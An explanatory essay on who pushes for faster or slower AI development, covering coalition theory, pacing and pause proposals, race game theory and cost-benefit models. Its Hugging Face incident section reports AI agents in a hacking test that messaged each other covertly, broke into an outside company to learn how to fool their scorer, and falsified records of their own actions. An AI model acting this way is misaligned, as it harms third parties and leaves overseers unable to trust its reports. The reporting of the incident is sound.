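# Who pushes for faster or slower AI development, and how they organise

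## What does it mean to speed AI up or slow it down?

Companies, investors, governments, trade unions and campaign groups disagree about how quickly people should build, release and use artificial intelligence, and they try to influence the pace. Much of the argument concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the chips and data centres that run them. An accelerator coalition is a group of actors that, on a given question, work together for faster AI development, release or construction, or against rules that would slow it. A brake coalition is a group of actors that, on a given question, work together to slow, limit or stop it. The same company or union often belongs to an accelerator coalition on one question and a brake coalition on another.

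Before 2023 the dispute ran mostly among researchers. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) urged divided communities of AI policy scholars to agree on policies without first settling their theoretical differences. In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems, and by June the investor Marc Andreessen was complaining of a "hysterical freakout" in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). American lawmaking on AI still looked bipartisan in its early years, according to Schiff, who surveyed 129 state legislators. By the November 2026 midterm elections the subject had reached ordinary voters. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of respondents said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

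### Four kinds of pace and their levers

"Pace" can mean four things. The first is how fast models gain capabilities in training, which researchers judge from test scores. The second is how soon companies release the models they have trained. The third is how quickly firms and public bodies adopt AI, and the fourth is how quickly manufacturers make chips and builders finish data centres.

These rates reinforce one another. New data centres allow larger training runs, better models win customers, and the customers' money pays for more data centres. But one rate can slow while another doesn't. For example, a company can keep a finished model from the public and still use it in-house to help build the next one, which slows release but not capability growth. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for the wider process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building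 their successors.

Capability growth depends first on money and computing power, or "compute". Investors and company boards control the money, while chip makers and cloud providers sell the compute. Governments influence who gets the compute through export rules. In the United States the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips American firms may sell to China, and in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, but none of those chips had shipped. The number of licensed chips is therefore a poor estimate of how much compute Chinese developers gained. In November the department also moved to stop Chinese developers from getting round the rules by renting restricted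 chips in data centres abroad. An export rule slows only the targeted country's developers, so a person can support it while wanting AI at home to advance as fast as possible.

Companies can slow AI development most directly, by stopping or limiting their own training runs. A pause halts some AI work for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow, without halting work, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing in a September 2026 essay. According to the newsletter writer Alberto's summary, the plan starts with embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company), moves on to coordination among laboratories in democracies, and ends with some form of international coordination that includes China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but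 President Trump rejected it.

Lawmakers have more ways to influence the release of models. Under a licensing system, a developer needs official approval before it releases a model. A looser arrangement lets developers release models freely unless an authority steps in. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for something of this kind in November 2026, when it called for a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The group also wants liability rules, which determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. Legislatures write these rules and courts apply them. They don't forbid releases, and they delay one only to the extent that the developer fears having to pay for harm.

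American states have used these levers more than the federal government has. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states and 150 enacted. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires AI laboratories to have their safety practices independently audited, a requirement no other American jurisdiction had at the time. Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction, with a White House action plan in July 2025, an executive order that December and legislative recommendations in March 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes all three as part of a drive to remove rules that the administration regards as obstacles to innovation. Congress could resolve the conflict through preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

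Adoption is harder for a national government to steer, because thousands of employers and agencies each decide what to buy. Unions can slow adoption through labour contracts, for instance with a clause that requires an employer to bargain before software takes over a task. State legislatures can restrict particular uses if the governor agrees. Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in Virginia, and Gavin Newsom rejected one on chatbots in California, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. Liability law can slow adoption or speed it up. A hospital may put off buying an AI system if it is unclear who would pay for the system's errors, and may go ahead once the law is clear.

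More groups can speed up or slow down construction than any other part of AI development, because a data centre needs land, power, water and electricians. Virginia attracted the industry with favourable zoning and tax breaks. Texas reversed course in 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data-centre permits until developers met conditions that included an audit by the grid operator. The Western Journal's *AI Companies and Major Unions Join Together for New Data Center Push* reports both the order and a 417 to 3 vote in the US House of Representatives to make data centres pay the extra utility costs they create.

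The supply of skilled labour also limits construction, and legislatures can't increase it by passing a law. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reports an industry survey in which 58% of construction firms said data-centre projects were increasing competition for workers.

### The advocacy coalition framework

The advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s, helps to explain who ends up working with whom. Textbooks of the time divided policymaking into stages. In *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier (1991) objected that these stages do not explain why policies change, and he looked for the cause in rival coalitions. He defined an advocacy coalition as actors from many public and private organisations, at all levels of government, who share basic beliefs and try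 over time to make the rules of government institutions serve their goals. These beliefs include both the goals and views about what causes what. "Policy brokers" stand between the coalitions and care more about the stability of the system than about either side's aims.

Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, give a tighter definition, in which members must share beliefs and also coordinate what they do. They sort beliefs into three layers:

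- deep core beliefs, which are general values;
- policy core beliefs, which concern the policy field as a whole;
- secondary beliefs, which concern narrower matters.

People give up their secondary beliefs first. We would therefore expect a coalition to bargain over details while its membership stays much the same for a decade or so. We would also expect a major policy change to usually need an outside shock, such as an economic upheaval or a change of government. Weible and Nohrstedt also describe a "devil shift", the tendency to exaggerate how powerful and malicious one's opponents are.

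Some studies find that coalition membership stays stable, while others find defections. Sabatier himself acknowledged another criticism, that the framework focuses on actors' beliefs and neglects what they stand to gain.

For a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) used Sabatier's framework to read submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, which preceded the EU's AI Act of 2024. Disagreement formed around coherent sets of beliefs that cut across industry and civil society. This is what one would expect from the framework, and it is a reason not to treat "industry" as a single side. But the submissions test only half of the framework, because they show what organisations believe and little about whom they work with.

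### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that companies were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained this by looking at the interests behind regulation, using the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers backed them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought that labour, like industry, seeks protection from several things, including technological change.

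Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* argued more strongly that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. The moral group gives a rule public standing and monitors its enforcement, while the commercial group pays some of the political costs. The commercial group's interest can be found in the details of a rule. Bootleggers, for example, want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because their cleaner western rivals lost their advantage.

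Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which has a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the Baptists spread moral panic about the technology and the Bootleggers take advantage of it. Andreessen also has a commercial interest, since his firm invests in technology companies that the rules would bind.

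Anthropic is the usual target of this charge. PYMNTS relays a report that some of the groups lobbying states for tougher AI rules receive support connected to the company, which favours safety requirements for the largest developers. Industry critics accuse it of seeking rules that could disadvantage competitors. Yandle advises reading the details of a rule, and his typical bootlegger rule is hard on newcomers and easy on established firms. A requirement that applies only to the largest developers would bind Anthropic and exempt small entrants, which counts against the simplest version of the accusation. Anthropic could still gain if it already does what the rule requires and its large rivals would have to spend heavily to comply. Checking this would require figures on each firm's compliance costs. Even proof of a commercial motive would not show whether the rule prevents harm.

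### Where the main actors stand

The table gives the usual position of each kind of actor. Individual members depart from it, and "no shared position" often hides a quarrel.

| Actor | Capability growth | Release | Adoption | Chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Several heads back pacing | Fast, some with outside evaluators | Fast | Fast |
| AI investors | Mostly fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |
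| Chip makers | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast, with wide freedom to export |
| US administration | Fast at home, slower in China | Fast, with few rules | Fast | Fast at home, with some limits on chips for China |
| US state governments | Few direct limits | Audits in Illinois | Limits on some uses, subject to veto | Once welcoming, now often stricter |
| Building-trades unions | No shared position | No shared position | Wary where AI threatens jobs | Fast |
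| Unions whose members AI could replace | No shared position | No shared position | Slower, and by negotiation | Divided |
| AI engineers and researchers | Divided | Divided | No shared position | No shared position |
| Safety campaign groups | Pacing, a pause or a ban | Only after safety checks | Secondary concern | Some want limits |
| Opponents of local data centres | No shared position | No shared position | No shared position | Slower, or none nearby |
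| Universities | Divided | Divided | Rules vary by institution | Want computing power for research |
| Media companies | Want consent and payment for training data | No shared position | Use AI while bargaining over it | No shared position |

*Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that unions like the construction work data centres bring but dislike the prospect that AI will replace other jobs. Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, near Washington, does close to half its work at data centres. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) describes how its political coordinator argues for new ones at local council meetings, although Gallup's polling finds that seven in ten people do not want AI data centres in their area. Most of the centres the local's members have built serve cloud storage, banking and streaming.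 The electricians thus support construction for the wages, which does not commit them to a view on whether employers should automate office work.

OpenAI took both sides in September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei's call for pacing and promised to admit independent evaluators. Later that month Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reported the launch of the American Infrastructure Alliance, which wants to work with governments on data centre standards and plans to push for more data centres in seven states. According to the Western Journal, its backers include OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the electricians' union.

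The two positions do not strictly conflict, because a company also needs data centres to run the models it already sells. But the same chips can often train a larger model later. As a company adds computing power, any promise to limit training depends more on whether outsiders can check what the chips are running.

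## What is the case for deliberately slowing AI?

People who want to slow AI believe that developers are making AI systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to understand and control them. Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, made an early case for slowing down in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Most people who feared an AI catastrophe were then looking for ways to make AI safer, and Grace asked why few had given much thought to delaying it. She argued that societies can hold back valuable technologies, as they had with nuclear energy and human cloning. She also doubted that a race between developers was as unavoidable as people assumed.

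The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems gain capabilities faster than people learn to understand and control them.
2. AI that helps to build its own successors may widen this gap.
3. Researchers and institutions can turn extra time into safety.
4. A company that takes this time alone will fall behind its rivals, so no company does.

Anyone who accepts all four will want companies to slow down together, or governments to make them do so.

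### Capability and control

Developers train a frontier model instead of writing its rules by hand, so they can measure what it does without knowing how it does it. In an essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He thought AI as a whole was further ahead than interpretability research, and at the time he proposed speeding that research up. A gap between capability and control therefore does not by itself justify slowing down, because faster safety work might also close it.

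By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought that was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more guarded. It says that a system that designs its successor without human help does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions are ready. Part of Anthropic's evidence is internal data, which outsiders can't easily check.

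Even if AI speeds up AI research, the gap need not widen, because AI can also do safety research. An Anthropic employee, writing for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers automated safety research very important for this reason. He still wants developers to be able to hold capabilities back, so that people have enough time at each stage to make sure the next systems will be safe. Whether the gap widens depends largely on which kind of research AI speeds up more. That may be capability research, because a test score quickly shows whether a new method works, while a model that behaves well in a safety test may behave differently elsewhere.

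### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was an incident during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that can act on a computer by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, but it had meant to keep the agents off the internet and most of them apart from each other.

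OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. Within hours they had worked out the hidden strings another way, but they expected the scoring program to check their method and fail them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

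OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 27 June its on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what followed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It was 20 July before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

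METR and OpenAI differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver. OpenAI also describes how much the agents reasoned about the scorer, so the difference is partly one of emphasis, but it affects the remedy because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

Commentators also disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that they had not really run amok. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue* that systems in this test are built to break into servers, and he blamed OpenAI's sloppiness. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered their work cheating. METR's findings a month later count against that suggestion. The agents'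 written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board joined in. Agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though always in small experiments.

The inquiry had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read much of the material. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time,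 and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's control over its agents lagged behind their capabilities. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI needed to build models more slowly, since closer monitoring might have caught the agents in June. Amodei's conclusion depends on his forecast that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. METR did not test this forecast. One of its investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and thought there might not be another.

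### A ban, pacing or slower deployment

Supporters of slowing AI disagree about how far to go, largely because they differ on how hard it is to make AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training shapes a model's behaviour but doesn't let developers choose its goals, so they expect a superintelligence to have goals that nobody intended. Engineers normally fix such faults after seeing something fail, but a system that could outwit its makers might not let them fix it, so they would have to succeed on the first try. If this is right, an extra year is far too little. The halt also has to cover every country, because a superintelligence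 built in one place would threaten people everywhere.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to pace AI development but not stop or pause it, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he writes, it would stop.

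Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and this is their main disagreement with Amodei. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts his own position on this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not think that even Anthropic's best practices are adequate for a race to superintelligence.

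Other people want slower deployment, so that workers and institutions have time to adapt. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly compared with AI. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Over the same period, a legislature might pass a law or two on the subject. A worker whose employer wants to automate her job also needs time, to retrain or to negotiate terms. People can accept this argument without believing that a catastrophe is coming. But a pause in training would do little for the worker, since her employer could still replace her with an existing model.

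People with these different aims may still join the same coalition to slow AI. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* is part of a dispute over whether people who fear a catastrophe should support a moratorium on data centres. Some would welcome the delay and join the wider movement against AI to steer it. Others argue that those who joined would have too little influence to get the policies that matter for safety, and so would help pass measures that do little for it.

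### What would you do with the extra time?

The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. The models could not act coherently by themselves or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying their risks, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine" for this research. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and if researchers used that time to advance alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). According to The Indian Express, he would also use the time for interpretability, longer testing and running AI companies more carefully.

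The Hugging Face inquiry gives this some support. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as a training run progressed. Researchers could hardly have learned this from a 2023 model. The investigators also benefited from extra time. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and each time they substantially revised their account of what had happened.

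Some people who wanted to stop earlier reject the idea that safety research had to wait for stronger models. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, had made a case similar to Amodei's in *AI pause will likely backfire*, arguing that a pause would make alignment research worse by limiting it to models no stronger than GPT-4. A critic commenting on her essay replied that several people had already challenged the claim that alignment research needs larger models.

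In 2023, governments could also have begun negotiating an agreement and working out how to monitor large data centres, which can take years and needs no AI model. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, even the results of studying models may be misleading, because a method that works on a model people can still switch off has not been shown to work on one they can't.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined an online debate about pausing, would rather have an international pause in two years than one now. A later pause could use AI that is better at helping with the problem. But he worries that arguing over the exact date could make any pause less likely, and he would prefer a world on the verge of an international pause to the present one. He calls his view very tentative. Waiting also carries a risk that is hard to estimate, because nobody knows in advance which model will be the last that people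 can safely study.

Other critics doubt that companies would use a delay to make AI safer. Amodei does not estimate how much risk a year of work would remove, and researchers have no agreed way to calculate it. A company that postpones a training run might have its engineers spend the time making the next run more efficient. The newsletter commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that when Anthropic delays a model to work on safety, Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough.

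Some people also doubt Anthropic's motives. In June 2026 the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa later told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) notes that the company's revenue would continue during a pause. These doubts are a reason for someone other than the company to check how it spends the time.

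### Saved-up computing power

Some opponents of a pause fear that it would make later progress more dangerous. While training was paused, manufacturers would continue to make chips and researchers would find ways to get more out of each one. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this saved-up capacity, usually called an overhang, at once.

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year. After a two-year pause, developers could train a model with four times the computing power used to train the last one. Without the pause, they would first have trained a model with twice the computing power, and everyone would have had a year to find its flaws.

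Supporters of a long halt answer that a proper pause would also restrict chips and research into better algorithms, and would not end until there was a consensus on safety. This would prevent the jump, but it is much harder to enforce, because a few researchers can work on algorithms with modest computers, whereas large data centres are easy to find. A simpler answer is to raise the limit in steps when the pause ends, so that developers have to build the intermediate models. Governments would then have to keep enforcing the limit while companies with idle chips will be pressing them to lift it.

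Pacing avoids part of the problem because companies continue to train and study new models. But it doesn't remove the problem if a company paces its training while adding data centres, as OpenAI's two positions in September 2026 would allow. Amodei's November essay partly addresses this. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under his proposal, an agency would block the training or deployment of a model above a threshold unless its safety had improved to match. A company would then not be allowed to jump ahead just because it had spare chips. But to block a training run before it starts, the agency would have to predict what the model will be able to do.

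### The race as a two-company game

A simple game shows why a company might not slow down voluntarily, even if doing so has these benefits. Two companies, A and B, each choose to pace or to race. The numbers in the table are invented, and a higher number is better for the company that receives it.

| What the companies do | Payoffs without a penalty (A, B) | Payoffs with a penalty of 2 for racing (A, B) |
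|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B paces | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| A paces, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a penalty, A does better by racing whatever B does, so game theorists say that racing dominates pacing. By racing rather than pacing, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Telling the companies that both would be better off pacing does not change the result, since each would still gain by racing after the other had agreed to pace.

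Now suppose that an outside body can verify which companies race, and takes 2 from any that do. If B paces, A gets 2 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and 1 by pacing. Each company now does better by pacing, whatever the other does, so both pace and get 3, and the penalty is never applied.

In this game any penalty above 1 is enough, because racing never gains a company more than 1. But this assumes that the outside body always catches a racer. If it catches a racer with probability *q*, a penalty of 2 becomes an expected penalty of 2*q*, and pacing dominates only when *q* is greater than one half. With a penalty of 4, catching more than a quarter of racers is enough. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same point about Anthropic's latest delay, since nobody outside the company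 saw the original starting date.

The payoff for pacing alone is at least plausible. The commentary also cites an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company may recover some of the loss. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract good staff and that rivals then copy those practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages others to race.

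The model also assumes that racing does not endanger the racer. Grace questioned this in 2022, pointing out that nobody gains from winning a race if the winner can't control what it has built. Suppose there is no penalty for racing, but accidents reduce each company's payoff from 2 to 0 when both race. A company whose rival races then gets 1 by pacing and 0 by racing, so racing no longer dominates. If racing alone is also disastrous, pacing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Some of the disagreement about racing is therefore about the risk itself, and evidence of danger could change a company's behaviour even if no regulator acts.

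Real companies also face this choice again with each new model, so a company can go slowly as long as its rival does, and speed up if the rival does. This could make cooperation easier, though each company would still need to see what the other was doing. Cooperation is harder with more than two companies, particularly if the regulator has no authority over some of them. An American penalty would not apply to a Chinese laboratory, and Amodei himself says that American companies should not slow down while Chinese ones are free to advance.

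The table also leaves out payoffs for anyone outside the companies, such as people an AI accident would harm or patients who would benefit if AI produced a treatment sooner.

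## What is the case against slowing it?

The best-known argument against slowing AI is that treatments would arrive later and patients would die waiting for them. Other opponents of a slowdown think that China would carry on regardless, that governments could not enforce a limit without intrusive surveillance, or that limits would leave AI in the hands of the state and a few large companies.

### Lives and growth

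In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is a form of murder. He expects AI to help with many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics.

He makes a similar argument about living standards. Populations are shrinking in developed countries and natural resources have limits, so he thinks only technology can keep economies growing. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the economic value it produces. If AI follows this pattern, a delay hurts the people who would have used it much more than it hurts the companies that sell it.

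Grace pointed to nuclear energy as proof that societies can hold back a valuable technology. Andreessen agrees that societies held it back, but calls doing so perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they are sure it is safe.

The manifesto borrows from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. One founder was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google researcher who posted as @BasedBeffJezos. He and his allies argued that civilisation grows by capturing and using ever more energy, that markets and technology drive this growth, and that people should speed it up rather than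 try to steer it from above. Andreessen insists that the machines work for people, unlike some early e/acc writers, who professed no particular loyalty to biological life. Still, he lists @BasedBeffJezos and another e/acc account, @bayeslord, first among his "patron saints".

Fortune (2023) replied by questioning whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and by pointing to the lives that AI could end. A limit on training new frontier models would leave existing medical systems in use, but it could also delay more capable general models that might be better at medical research. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, went into AI because he expected it to become the best way to speed up the search for treatments. He accepts that delay has drawbacks but still wants to slow AI development.

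### A break-even sum

Suppose that a year's delay would lead to 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.125 percentage points (10 million divided by 8 billion). Lowering the chance from 5% to 4.8% would be enough, because it would save 16 million lives on average, compared with the 10 million lost.

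The numbers are illustrative, and the table shows how the answer changes with them. The 62 million in the third row is the number of people who die in a year, at 170,000 a day.

| Assumption | Lives lost to a year's delay | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 million | 8 billion | 0.125 points |
| AI would save fewer people | 1 million | 8 billion | 0.0125 points |
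| AI would prevent every death | 62 million | 8 billion | 0.78 points |
| 72 billion future people also count | 10 million | 80 billion | 0.0125 points |

Even if AI would prevent every death, the reduction in catastrophic risk needed to justify a year's delay is less than one percentage point. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% can easily believe that a year of safety work would achieve this, since it would only have to remove about a twenty-fifth of the risk. For someone who puts the chance at 1%, it would have to remove more than three quarters of the risk.

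The calculation favours delay less if people doubt that delay helps. If delay has a one in four chance of lowering the risk and otherwise changes nothing, then to be worthwhile it has to lower the risk by 0.5 points when it works.

A delay might also raise the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. If a delay could lower or raise the risk by one percentage point, the starting case favours it only for someone who is more than 56% sure that it would lower the risk. At 60% the delay saves 16 million lives on average, but at 55% it saves only 8 million, fewer than the delay loses. If AI would prevent every death, the required confidence rises to 89%.

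### How long would it be worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance of failure. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be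 33%.

In his second model people can wait while safety work lowers the risk. The best waiting time *t* is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p* (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Here *p* is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). For example, take a starting risk of 20% and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then *r* is about 0.105, the bracket is about 1.07, and the best wait is about eight months.

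*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results for other cases:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
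| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety work achieves nothing, people die while they wait and gain nothing from it, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even when the risk is 80%. But small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result. With no safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching if people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before.

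Bostrom also uses an annual death rate of one in 40, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, about three times the real number. With the real rate, the eight-month wait in the example becomes about 11 years. That figure is somewhat too high, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but Bostrom's rate clearly makes short delays look more harmful than they are.

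In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. Davidson prefers a later pause for a similar reason. Bostrom also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

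The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also cares about future generations, which the models leave out. Bostrom himself once argued that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. By that standard, a delay that leads to 10 million deaths is justified if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

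Bostrom answered similar objections in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that governments in practice spend far more on their current citizens than on people who don't exist yet. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. Another asked why Bostrom gave so little attention to other ways of extending life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, and he thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress. If it does, Andreessen's patients have less to lose from delaying superintelligence.

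### Would China slow down too?

Andreessen warns in his manifesto that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals. President Trump made a similar argument when he turned down Amodei's proposal in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto. The administration does accept some checks on AI companies. Amodei notes that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the White House has also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

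Amodei shares the worry about authoritarian rivals, but he thinks the United States can slow down without losing if it keeps its export controls while seeking a safety agreement with China.

Whether this works depends on how far ahead American companies are. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are less confident. They write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that hostile states can match frontier capabilities within months. If they are right, American companies could slow down by themselves for a few months, but would need China to slow down as well to gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

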